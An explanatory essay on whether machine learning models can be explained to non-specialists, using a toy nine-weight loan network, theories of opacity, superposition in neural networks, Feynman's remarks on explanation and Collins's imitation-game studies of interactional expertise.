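# Can machine learning models be explained to non-specialists?

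## What is to be explained, and to whom

Machine learning is a way of programming computers by example. People supply a large set of past cases, and a procedure adjusts a model until its answers fit them. Insurers, banks and hospitals use such models to make or support decisions, and somebody then has to explain the models to people who have never studied machine learning. Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, once had to do this for a large insurance corporation, and could not. The client, he said, "didn't have the training in machine learning". The neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein, who reports the remark in Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016), writes that training may not have helped, because the model was a neural network and nobody quite knows how those work.

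On Malioutov's account, a course of study would have enabled the insurer to understand the model. On Bornstein's, it would have left the insurer in Malioutov's position, able to build the model but unable to say why it gave its answers. One episode cannot settle this, and Bornstein's reply is a conjecture about experts whom nobody asked. But Bornstein calls the insurer mathematically sophisticated, and it still settled for a simpler model, so fear of numbers does not explain its choice. In this debate, a specialist is someone with the training to build or study machine learning models, and a non-specialist is anyone without that training, however expert in medicine, insurance or chess.

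### A network with nine numbers

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units, or neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), passes the total through a simple function, and sends the result to other neurons. According to *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a weight expresses how important an input is to the neuron's output.

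A toy example shows all the parts. Suppose a bank wants to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. Let x1 be the applicant's income and x2 the applicant's debts, both in tens of thousands. Two neurons stand between the inputs and the output, and specialists call them hidden units for that reason:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − 2)

The expression max(0, …) keeps a positive result and replaces a negative one with zero. The output neuron combines the two hidden units into a score:

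score = −1 + 1.5 h1 − h2

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a probability of repayment. Any score gives a value between 0 and 1, and a score of zero gives 50%. The bank grants the loan if the probability is 50% or more.

An applicant who earns 30,000 and owes 30,000 has x1 = 3 and x2 = 3. Then h1 = max(0, 0) = 0 and h2 = max(0, 1) = 1. The score is −1 + 0 − 1 = −2, which the logistic function converts into about 0.12. This is the network's estimate of the chance of repayment, 12%, and the bank refuses the loan.

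Nine numbers determine everything this network does. The first hidden unit has weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of 0, the second has weights of 0 and 1 and a bias of −2, and the output neuron has weights of 1.5 and −1 and a bias of −1. People often loosely call all nine numbers the weights.

In a real bank, those numbers would be set by training, not by hand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual process. Researchers supply past cases with known outcomes, give the network some initial weights, and use a loss function to measure how far its predictions are from the known outcomes. A learning algorithm then changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. After training, the researchers test the network on new cases.

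As an example of a single step, suppose the bank's records contain a person with the same income and debts as the applicant above, who did repay. The network's 12% was then too low. Changing the weight on h2 from −1 to −0.9 raises the score to −1.9 and the probability to 13%. Changing the weight of 1.5 would have no effect for this person, because it multiplies h1, which is zero. Training repeats such adjustments a vast number of times over all the records. Each is a compromise, since a change that improves the prediction for one applicant can worsen it for another. Each adjustment also has to be small and have only a small effect. Neural Networks and Deep Learning contrasts this with the perceptron, an early kind of neuron whose output was either 0 or 1. A slight change to one weight could flip a perceptron's output and upset the network's behaviour on every other case, which made gradual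 improvement hard.

Zednik (2019) notes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose a network's general layout, learning algorithm and data, but typically not the values of its weights. In that sense, they do not wholly determine how the network solves its problem. With nine weights this hardly matters, because anyone can read them. AlexNet, a well-known network that sorts photographs into categories, has over 60 million. Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist whom Bornstein interviewed, said that anyone claiming some understanding of AlexNet would need some understanding of those 60 million numbers. Reading them aloud at one per second, day and night, would take almost two years and would not explain how the network works.

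### Procedure, model, decision

An applicant who asks a bank to explain its "AI" might be asking about the training procedure that produced the network's weights, the trained network that will process every future application in the same way, or the single pass through that network that led to the applicant's own refusal. Explaining one of these may not explain the others, and people who call models "black boxes" often don't specify which one they mean.

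The training procedure is the easiest to teach. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, hold that nothing about it is mysterious. Working code is freely available, and students in a first machine learning course often have to write their own version of backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Malioutov's diagnosis looks right for the training procedure, at least, since the insurer's staff could have taken such a course.

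The course teaches a procedure, though, and people can use a procedure without knowing why it works. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that for linear models, which add up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks (those with many layers of hidden units). Ten years later, Stein and Raidl make a similar point about designers, who have full access to the training process and still do not understand how the weights evolve. They list phenomena that surprised researchers, including benign overfitting, in which a network fits even the errors in its training data yet predicts new cases well. They explain this opacity by comparing training to the complex systems of natural science. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones,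 each adjustment affects the next, and the course of training depends on the particular data. Since learning relies on these properties, they conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. Their argument rests on an analogy and their conclusion is tentative, but it means that students' ability to code the procedure is not enough to show that people understand it.

The problem is worse for the trained model. Duede and Davey grant that anyone with access can inspect its weights, but they argue that nobody can survey them, meaning take them in and see what rule they carry out. They separate this problem from sheer length by comparing the model with an older computer program. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to help prove that four colours suffice for any map. The program took more than a month to check 1,834 cases, and no person can verify the result step by step.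 Yet Appel and Haken knew exactly what it was doing at each step, because it did what they would have done, only faster. If a neural network learned to judge the same cases, an observer could tell which case it was processing but not how it was judging it. On this view, a long calculation is still intelligible if it follows a known rule, and AlexNet is hard to understand because no such rule is available, not only because it contains 60 million numbers.

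Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. The loan network meets this standard easily. A decision tree with thousands of branches would not, though textbooks tend to present decision trees as the readable alternative to neural networks. A model is therefore not opaque just because it is a neural network, and the claim that neural networks resist explanation must be about networks of useful size.

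A single decision is the narrowest of the three objects of explanation, and usually the one that matters to the person it affects. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises Anders Søgaard's distinction between not knowing why a network gives a particular output for a given input and not knowing why training gave its weights their values. The arithmetic above fully explains one applicant's refusal, but someone who followed every line of it could still be wrong about the next applicant. For larger networks, Lipton describes after-the-fact explanations, which give useful information about a prediction without revealing how the model produced it. For example, a diagnostic model might present similar past patients. He observes that people explain themselves in much the same way, giving reasons for their choices without knowing how their brains produced them.

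### Who is asking

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, propose that researchers ask to whom a system is interpretable instead of whether it is. They distinguish six roles, all of which can be seen in a loan application. Creators build the system. Operators, the staff at the counter, enter the applicant's details and read the result. Executors are the senior employees who decide what the lender does with such results. The applicant is the decision-subject, and the past borrowers whose records were used to train the system are data-subjects. Examiners, such as the financial regulator or an ombudsman, investigate when something has gone wrong.

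These six fall into three audiences for explanation. Specialists are mostly the creators. Explainers, such as loan officers, regulators, doctors and journalists, must account to others for a model they didn't build. The third audience is users and people affected by the model, who may never have to explain it to anyone but have to live with what it does. These audiences overlap. A regulator may employ specialists, and a doctor is a user when consulting a diagnostic system and an explainer when discussing its results with a patient. Tomsett and colleagues call it debatable whether the doctor or the patient decides on a treatment, and list both as executors.

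These audiences want different and sometimes conflicting things. Creators want to improve the system. The refused applicant wants to know how to get a better score or challenge the refusal, while the lender may worry that an applicant who understands the model too well will game it. Most of the literature comes from people who build AI systems, study their theory or scrutinise their ethics. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), users generally contribute little to it, so specialists have largely defined what a good explanation for non-specialists would be.

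Opacity also depends on the person, not on the system alone. Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to someone at a given time if they do not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. The elements that matter vary from person to person. A bank teller can operate the loan system knowing only what kind of figure goes in each box and which output to pass on, while a software engineer needs to know what happens in between. Zednik argues that for many people, the weights are the wrong thing to cite in an explanation. This can be true even for specialists, since developers usually have access to every weight and are often the first to ask for further explanation.

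### What counts as understanding

Part of the disagreement arises because "understanding" can refer to two kinds of knowledge. Quantified knowledge describes a model in equations and measurements: its weights, its error rates, the curve of its loss during training, and the values its hidden units take for a given input (their activations). Malioutov had plenty of this. Qualitative understanding is the ability to say, without calculating, how a system will tend to behave and why. An experienced sailor has this understanding of a boat, usually without knowing any fluid dynamics. Malioutov's client, an insurer, seems to have wanted something similar, since Malioutov told Bornstein that its people "really value intuition highly".

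A person can have either without the other. Someone with the nine numbers and a calculator can process loan applications all day and form no general picture of whom the network favours. Whether a few sentences could convey that picture faithfully is a separate question. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually computes. If a loan officer told the refused applicant that the bank had worried about her age, she might find the reason plausible, and age might even predict repayment. The explanation would still be unfaithful, because the network has no input for age.

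Such an error is easy to catch with nine weights, but it may not be in a large network. Yosinski, examining a large network with his own software tool, found a neuron that seemed to respond to faces. A non-specialist could use the sentence "this neuron looks for faces". He then had the tool construct images that would excite particular neurons in AlexNet as strongly as possible. When he limited it to images with the structure of real photographs, it produced ghostly but recognisable versions of the expected objects. Without that constraint, it often produced what looked to people like pure static. The sentence about faces may therefore be true of photographs but not of other images. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who builds rule-based models instead, told Bornstein that a complex model has many possible explanations, and asked, "Do you just pick the one you 'want'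 to be correct?"

### Secrecy, illiteracy, mismatch

In 2016 Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity, and later writers keep returning to her list. One is secrecy. Companies and states conceal how their systems work, either because the method is valuable or because people who knew it could manipulate the results. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a blog post on Burrell's paper, gives Google's ranking of web pages as an example of both motives. The insurance story also involves some secrecy, since Bornstein's article begins by noting that Malioutov can't say much about what he built, presumably because it belonged to a client.

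Burrell's next source of opacity is technical illiteracy, where people can see the system but can't understand it. *Data over dialogue* (2025) compares them to a motorist who lifts the bonnet, inspects the engine and learns nothing. Philosophical Disquisitions lists several remedies: programming lessons in schools, computer scientists who give time to the public, and journalists trained to translate technical material.

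The last source of opacity is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in high dimensions and what Burrell calls "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Each weight is one dimension, a direction in which training can move the network. The loan network has nine weights and AlexNet has more than 60 million. Training adjusts them together towards whatever combination lowers the loss, without favouring combinations that a person could describe. Philosophical Disquisitions concludes that public education cannot easily remove this kind of opacity, because people cannot learn to think like the algorithm. The category is a little untidy, since the post also includes cluttered code that large teams have patched together over the years. Such code is a nuisance to specialists, but they can sort it out with enough time.

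The dispute over whether non-specialists can understand these models is about illiteracy and mismatch, not secrecy. Malioutov blames illiteracy and Bornstein, in reply, blames mismatch, and both positions would stand even if the insurer had published every weight of Malioutov's network. Burrell holds that people often conflate her forms of opacity, and these two are easy to conflate because someone without the training sees a page of meaningless numbers either way. One test is whether an expert can understand the page. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses the term "shallow" for opacity that affects only users and the people whose data the system handles, and "standard" for the opacity of neural networks, which extends to experts.

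The test is less clear-cut than it sounds, because an expert can fail it for more than one reason. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) separates systems that are opaque in practice, to people who lack some capacity they would need, from systems that are opaque in principle. It adds that technical illiteracy is only one practical limit, since even technically literate people can't make sense of so much training data and so many weights. An expert who cannot understand 60 million weights may therefore be facing a system that no one could understand, or may only have run out of time. Humphreys has a stronger notion of opacity, for systems that a person cannot possibly come to know. Zednik points out that even this impossibility is practical, because it depends on the person's time, money and computing power, so better techniques of analysis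 could reduce this kind of opacity.

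## The view that non-specialists lack only the training

Malioutov's remark about his client's lack of training is a whole argument in miniature. At full length it has four steps:

1. Specialists understand machine learning models.
2. Their understanding rests on abstractions that take years to learn.
3. An explanation has to end in things the listener already grasps.
4. A listener without those years lacks the things in which an explanation of a model would have to end, so the obstacle is the listener's preparation and not the model.

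Physics and medicine also take training to understand, and nobody concludes that they are inexplicable. A patient who can't follow a research paper on her illness assumes that she could have followed it after medical school.

The claim that specialists understand the models is the easiest to dispute. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by 27 researchers, write of neural networks that "we do not understand how they work". But the argument requires only that specialists understand models considerably better than other people do, and that they do so because of their training. A doctor can likewise understand an illness better than the patient does without understanding all of it.

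### An idea as a direction

Specialists often tell each other that a network represents an idea as a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. An "idea" can be almost anything in the input, such as the mood of a film review or the latitude of a city. Specialists call this claim the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) popularized it, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted two new papers using the name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The claim is a fair example of what a specialist learns, and it can be broken into steps.

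The training starts with treating a list of numbers as a point. The loan network has two hidden units, which output 0 and 1 for the refused applicant. Those numbers mark a point on graph paper, zero steps across and one step up. A third unit would add a third axis, so the point would be in three-dimensional space. A layer of 10,000 units outputs 10,000 numbers, which mathematicians treat as a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Even specialists can't picture such a space, but they can work in it because the rules for lengths and angles are the same for 10,000 numbers as for three.

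A direction is also a list of numbers, which gives the distance to move along each axis. Suppose a network reads text with a layer of three units, and its direction for the idea of money is (0.6, 0.8, 0). For some sentence, the units output (3, 1, 2). To find how much "money" the sentence contains, multiply the lists entry by entry and add the results:

3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6

This sum is the dot product, which measures how far the point lies in the given direction. A sentence that produced (0, 0, 5) would score zero for money, even though the third unit is active, because that point lies at a right angle to the money direction.

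The network can represent a second idea, that the text asks a question, with the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0). The dot product of the two directions is 0.48 − 0.48 + 0 = 0, so they are perpendicular. This lets the network change one idea without changing the other. The sentence scores 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8 for being a question. Adding one unit of "money" moves the sentence's point to (3.6, 1.8, 2), which raises the money score from 2.6 to 3.6 and leaves the question score at 1.8.

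But the first unit contributes to both scores. Anyone who watched only that unit would see it respond to money and to questions, and might look for a connection between the two when there is none. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains this geometrically. The axes that come with the network's design need not match the directions the network learns in training, so a single axis can overlap with several of those directions. Elhage and colleagues report that in large language models, which are networks trained to continue text, a single neuron rarely seems to match a single clear idea.

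A space can have only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions, so a space with 10,000 dimensions can have 10,000. If a network's ideas all had to be exactly perpendicular, it could therefore store no more ideas than it had units. It can store far more if the directions only need to be almost perpendicular, but intuitions from ordinary space are misleading about this.

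Coin tosses show why two random directions in 10,000 dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. If we build each direction by tossing a coin for every entry, writing 0.01 for heads and −0.01 for tails, their dot product is the sum of 10,000 products, each equally likely to be 0.0001 or −0.0001. These mostly cancel. In 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the dot product is typically about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 in size. For directions of this length, a dot product of 1 would mean they were identical, and 0 would mean they were exactly perpendicular. A value of 0.01 puts them within about 0.6 of a degree of a right angle. In three dimensions, with the entries rescaled to keep the same length, the dot product is never smaller than a third in size.

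This leaves room for a very large number of directions. If someone made a billion directions in 10,000 dimensions by tossing coins, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, implies that the chance of even one pair overlapping by more than 0.1 would be at most about one in 5,000.

Small overlaps still cause errors. Suppose each idea present in a sentence has a strength of 1. When the network reads one idea, each of the others adds an error of about 0.01, upwards or downwards. With 25 other ideas present, the total error is typically about 0.05, which is harmless. With 10,000, it is about 1, as large as the strength of the idea being read. The scheme therefore works only if ideas are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in any one input. Bridges and tax law, for example, are absent from most sentences.

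Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in small networks that had only two dimensions in which to store five features of differing importance. When the features were usually all present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were usually absent, networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, which the researchers call superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) compares such a network to a compressed version of a larger, imaginary one in which each neuron represents one concept.

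Even specialists can forget that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Some considered it a discovery that the directions for unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular. As Lee and colleagues recount, others then weakened the finding by pointing out that random directions are too.

### A dial for each idea

A journalist who had only one sentence to explain this might write that the network has a dial for each idea. The comparison correctly conveys that an idea can be present to varying degrees and that researchers can turn it up. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased the model's activation in that direction, its text shifted towards the bridge.

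The money direction is a way of combining the network's units, all of which are also used in other combinations. So, unlike a dial, it is not a part that an engineer could find and unscrew.

Directions also differ from dials in that overlapping ones can't be adjusted separately. Researchers estimate a direction from a limited set of example texts, so it can pick up whatever else those texts had in common. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes such a direction as contaminated. For example, if a "politeness" direction was estimated from business letters, increasing it might also produce more business language.

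The word "each" is also too strong. Lee and colleagues list ideas that networks represent in other shapes. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which fits a repeating week, and numbers in addition problems form a spiral. Researchers looked for a direction for some relations, such as that between a company and its chief executive, and found none. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are clean, separate directions "almost certainly false" for models of this type, but accepts that directions approximate some features well enough to be useful.

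It is also easy to describe what a network represents in the wrong terms. Researchers trained a network on records of the board game Othello and then tried to read the state of the board from its activations. When they looked for directions that separated black pieces from white, they were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when they looked for directions that separated the current player's pieces from the opponent's, a distinction that a spectator would not have chosen.

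The popular version would therefore mislead people who rely on it. A regulator, for example, would expect a company to be able to find the part of a model responsible for discrimination and turn it off without changing anything else. "Each idea is a blend of many units, and the blends overlap a little" is just as easy to read and avoids the worst errors. It still uses the word "each", but it doesn't imply that every idea has its own separate part of the model.

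This counts against the claim that the abstractions take years to learn. The steps above need only school arithmetic, apart from the figure for a billion directions. A defender of the training argument would answer that following one abstraction is different from being able to use it. A specialist can use hundreds and knows when each one fails. A reader of the better sentence could not yet say why the overlaps are harmless, or when they would stop being harmless.

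### Where explanations stop

The physicist Richard Feynman gave a well-known statement of the premise that an explanation must end in something familiar. In *Physics is fun to imagine* (BBC television, 1983), an interviewer asked him why two magnets repel each other, and Feynman first asked what would count as an answer. He said that Aunt Minnie is in hospital because she slipped on the ice and broke her hip. That explanation satisfies people, but it wouldn't satisfy a visitor from another planet who didn't know why a broken hip sends anyone to hospital. The visitor could also ask why her husband called for help, or why ice is slippery. Feynman told the interviewer that anyone who explains a "why" has to be "in some framework that you allow something to be true" (transcript, *Richard Feynman on Why Questions*).

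What Feynman could say about magnets therefore depended on the listener. He could tell a physics student how magnetic forces relate to electrical ones, but he could tell the interviewer only that magnets repel and that this was one of the elements of the world. He refused to compare the force to rubber bands and called the comparison cheating, because no bands connect the magnets and the picture would soon cause trouble. A curious listener would also ask why rubber bands pull back, and Feynman would have to answer with electrical forces, which the bands were supposed to explain.

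Like the rubber band, the dial is a familiar object that is not actually there. But the dial analogy isn't circular, because how a dial works can be explained without overlapping directions.

Feynman's answer supports the training argument less clearly than it seems to. He ended by saying that he could not explain the force in terms of anything more familiar to the interviewer because he did not understand it in those terms himself. On that account, physics students become willing to take more things as given, rather than learning to trace magnetism back to things everybody knows. If specialists in machine learning are in the same position, they differ from other people partly because they have stopped asking certain questions, which may reflect understanding or only habit.

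Listeners can also be satisfied too early. Feynman said that ice is slippery because pressure melts its surface, though he hedged with "they say". This explanation ended in familiar things, and a listener could have been content with it, but a commenter on the transcript notes that it has since fallen out of favour.

Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, apply the interview's point to computers. They complain that most methods for explaining AI systems describe a model's inner workings without regard for who will read the description. On their scale of explanatory systems, from level 0 to level 4, only systems at level 3 or above take account of what the listener knows. They also judge an explanation by the listener's satisfaction, a standard that the ice example gives some reason to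 resist.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, uses the term "inferential distance" for the number of steps of inference between what a listener already accepts and what a speaker wants to convey (*Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, 2007). He argues that everyone in a band of hunter-gatherers shared the same background, so a person who had found an oasis needed to explain only where it was. Conclusions in modern science may be a hundred steps from common knowledge, but people still talk as if one step were enough. For example, a biologist might defend evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist, who has learned to value simplicity in a theory, finds this a strong argument, but someone without that background finds it only mildly interesting, and the biologist concludes that non-scientists are idiots.

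The evolutionary story is speculation, and Yudkowsky offers no data for it, but his practical point doesn't depend on it. When explanations fail, he writes, the explainer has usually gone back one step and needed to go back two or more. That puts some of the blame on the specialist. It also means that explaining and teaching differ only in length, since a course is an explanation that goes back far enough. In this form the training argument is hard to deny, because every specialist was once a non-specialist and learned the material somehow. Its opponents can accept this and still question whether training is enough. A student may learn everything from arithmetic to superposition and still not know why a particular model refused a particular loan, because nobody has worked out how to get from one to the other.

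### Fluency without practice

If the training is long, it matters whether everyone needs the same training. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has spent much of his career among physicists who try to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. He had not studied physics beyond A-level, the English school-leaving examination, according to Physics World. But by the late 1990s he was arguing with the physicists about technical matters. He called this ability interactional expertise. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) defines it as fluency in the language of a specialist field, acquired by talking with its members without doing their work. Contributory expertise, by contrast, is the ability to do the work.

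Their boldest claim is that a fluent outsider could in principle match a practitioner in any test that involves language alone. They call it a conjecture and admit it may be wrong. If it is right, then for purposes of conversation and judgement, someone could understand machine learning models as well as specialists do without being able to build one.

In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes a test in which he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions set by another physicist in the field. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read the answers, with the names hidden, and tried to pick out Collins. Seven could not tell, and two took Collins for the physicist.

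The result concerns only Collins and one set of questions, and the rules helped him. Collins and Evans note that the test banned mathematical and algebraic questions, and that somebody edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The result shows that Collins could talk about physics like a physicist when nobody asked him to calculate, which he says he couldn't do. That limit is less damaging than it sounds for anyone who wants to explain models in words. The philosopher Henk de Regt even holds that scientists can understand a theory without calculating.

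A repeat in 2015 says more about what kind of preparation counts. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked eight answers from each participant, without knowing who had written them, for a maximum of 32 points:

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 |
| Collins | 25 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 |

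The astronomers and astrophysicists had physics degrees and strong mathematics, but scored only two points more than the social scientists. Collins, who had neither, scored six points more than the astronomers and astrophysicists. The groups are tiny, and Collins took part in an exercise he designed, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, if general scientific training mattered most, the astronomers and astrophysicists should have outscored him. This evidence suggests that a lawyer who spends years among the builders of a model might discuss it better than a physicist who has only read about it.

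Two social scientists with no knowledge of the field also marked the answers. They gave each of the four groups between 17 and 20 points, with Collins at the top. People without the preparation could barely tell who had it, which is a problem for anyone choosing an explainer.

Collins's fluency took years too. Collins and Evans put it at nearly a decade of deep immersion, during which he spent more hours with the physicists than with his fellow sociologists. A refused loan applicant can't do that, so the test doesn't directly help her. It also doesn't show that a good popular book would be enough. Collins makes this point with a transcript of his argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish claimed that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced unwanted noise to the necessary level, so only the greater length was still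 needed. Collins stops the transcript there and invites readers who think they have followed his clear account of the science to work out what he should say next. He had asked whether the prototype had run in the configuration that the large detector would need. It had not, and Barish conceded that a new configuration could bring some new noise, though not of a fundamental kind. Collins tells readers who can't think of some such reply that they know less than they feel they know.

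The objection about time is correct, but it barely weakens the training argument, because people who hold that view already say that preparation takes years. Collins's case suggests that those years could be spent as he spent his, on lunches, conferences and arguments. An explainer such as a medical journalist or an official at a financial regulator could plausibly do that for some years, even if a second degree would be out of the question.

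A more serious difficulty is that the physicists measured Collins against themselves. Fluency in a field's language is only as good as the knowledge of the specialists who speak it. Gravitational-wave physicists had an established theory of their subject. If specialists in machine learning are themselves unsure why their models behave as they do, an outsider who spends ten years with them will learn their vocabulary but remain as unsure as they are.

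### Courses, emissaries and a possible refutation

People who think that lack of training is the obstacle recommend more of it. Some of this training is easy to provide. Barez and colleagues publish notebooks of working code alongside their survey, so that readers can reproduce its main findings and build intuition by experiment. But Collins and Evans deny that ordinary classroom teaching produces interactional expertise, because it leaves out what insiders know about one another. In 1996, for example, the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper in which he claimed to have new evidence for gravitational waves. Collins writes that to an outsider the paper looked like it might win a Nobel Prize, but when he asked around the field, he found that nobody else had read it. The others had stopped believing Weber years before.

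Most people, then, would have to rely on someone else who has the training. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) describes how former astrophysicists joined the gravitational-wave community, learned its language and represented their old field there. A hospital could similarly send a doctor to work with the developers of its diagnostic system. The doctor would have to keep going back to stay up to date. In the 2015 test, Collins was sure that he had answered one question correctly and the physicists had not, but his answer had been correct ten years earlier and he had missed the change.

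Institutions would also need a way to tell an emissary from an enthusiast. Collins and Evans warn against treating strong engagement as expertise. Their example is parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism, and who cared deeply but were not equipped to judge the medical evidence. Collins and Evans suggest asking how long a person has spent among the specialists, and whether that person knows without being told which publications the specialists take seriously.

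Two kinds of result would count heavily against the training argument. If people with no training understood a model about as well as specialists after a short explanation, the years of training would be unnecessary. If specialists did no better than everyone else, those years wouldn't help. Researchers could look for both results with a version of Collins's test. They would ask specialists, fluent outsiders and people with no preparation questions about a trained model, such as what else will change if someone turns up the direction for money. They could then run the model and score the answers against what it did, so they wouldn't need a panel of experts to judge them. If the specialists and fluent outsiders gave the same answers and those answers were wrong, this would suggest that their training had taught them how to talk about the model but not how it works.

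## The view that the obstacle lies in the networks themselves

When Bornstein doubted that training would have helped Malioutov's insurer, he may have meant only that nobody yet understood neural networks in 2016. Others suspect that a trained network may have no description that is both accurate and short enough for a human mind, in which case no schooling could supply one. Nguyen (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that networks carry out computations for which "no succinct or human-comprehensible description may exist". If so, the mismatch Burrell describes between high-dimensional optimisation and human reasoning is permanent.

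### Accurate and short

The loan network has a description of this kind. Solving its equations for the point where the score reaches zero reduces its nine numbers to one rule. The bank lends if the applicant's income exceeds her debts by at least 6,667, and the required margin rises by 6,667 for every 10,000 of debt above 20,000. Apart from rounding, the rule matches every decision the network could make. It doesn't mention hidden units, and a loan officer could apply it by hand. It omits the probabilities, so the refused applicant wouldn't learn from it that the network calculated her chance of repaying as 12%.

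Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that a 100% accurate interpretation would be the original model itself, so every after-the-fact interpretation is inaccurate to some degree. The lending rule is a counterexample, because it matches the network's decisions exactly without being the network. The important question is whether any such rule exists for a large network.

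A counting argument suggests that few rules can be stated briefly. Suppose a bank asks 20 yes-or-no questions. Applicants can answer them in 2^20 ways, or about a million, and a lending rule assigns "lend" or "refuse" to each. That makes 2^1,048,576 possible rules. But there are only about 2^15,610 texts of 1,000 words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. Even if each text stated a different rule, together they would cover a vanishingly small share of the possible rules. With 30 questions, even book-length texts would cover a vanishingly small share.

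The argument proves that a rule can lack a short description, but does not settle whether the networks people use lack one. Most possible rules would look like a list of a million coin tosses, and no lender could learn one from past cases. Trained networks, however, are not chosen at random from all possible rules. Borrowers' records contain patterns, and a network that predicts new cases well has presumably captured some of them.

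Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, points to repeated findings that too much information overwhelms readers, which limits how long an explanation can be. As models grow, explanations therefore have to compress more and lose more. A 300-word explanation of AlexNet, which has 60 million weights, has one word for every 200,000 weights. The worry is sensible, but it treats every weight as if it carried information the reader needs. Sarkar also mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. If that is right, the number of weights exaggerates how much there is to explain.

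### The same kind of mind

The strong form of this claim is usually called essential epistemic opacity, a term from Paul Humphreys, whose weaker definition of opacity Zednik adopts. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process essentially epistemically opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything that matters for relying on its results. Education can remove ordinary opacity, which depends on what a person currently knows, but not essential opacity, which depends on things like memory, speed of thought and length of life. In these respects, Malioutov was no better placed than his client.

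The definition of essential opacity is also weaker than it sounds, because it is always relative to some kind of knower. A being with a much larger memory might grasp AlexNet at a glance. Calling a network essentially opaque to humans is therefore a claim about human abilities as well as about the network.

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) applies the definition to neural networks. He grants that they are fully transparent as mathematics, but says people generally can't translate the weights into statements about the subject, such as borrowers or tumours, or see how the parts contribute to the answer. For him, the things a scientist would have to know include both the rule a network follows and how its weights carry it out.

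Much depends on which steps are on that list, and Stein and Raidl observe that writers on computer simulation often leave this vague. Some count only the steps of the calculation, while others include every choice that went into building the model. If the list is that broad, hardly anybody knows everything relevant about a car, yet mechanics still understand cars. Similarly, a person who can't know everything relevant to a network might know enough to answer the applicant.

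Lipton's simulatability is a more definite standard, which a model meets if a person could step through its calculation in reasonable time. Lipton accepts that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. An hour and a forty-year career of 2,000 hours a year differ by a factor of 80,000. Reading AlexNet's weights at one a second would take two years without sleep, or a little over eight years of office hours, which fits within one career. Mistral Large 4, a language model from the French company Mistral AI (October 2026), has roughly 1.05 trillion weights. Reading those would take about 33,000 years without sleep, or more than 3,600 careers, which is too long under any interpretation of "reasonable".

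These figures cover only the time needed to read each weight once, and calculating an output by hand could take more or less time. For AlexNet it would take much longer, because the network applies many of its weights repeatedly across a single photograph. Many of the largest language models, though, use only some of their weights for each piece of text. If a model used 5% of its 1.05 trillion weights, a person handling one weight a second would still need about 1,700 years to produce a word.

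Reading a whole model can take far more effort than following one of its predictions, as decision trees show. A tree in which each applicant answers 20 yes-or-no questions can contain about a million questions, because every answer leads to a different next question. At one question per second, reading the whole tree would take 12 days without a break, while following one applicant's path would take 20 seconds. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two types, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

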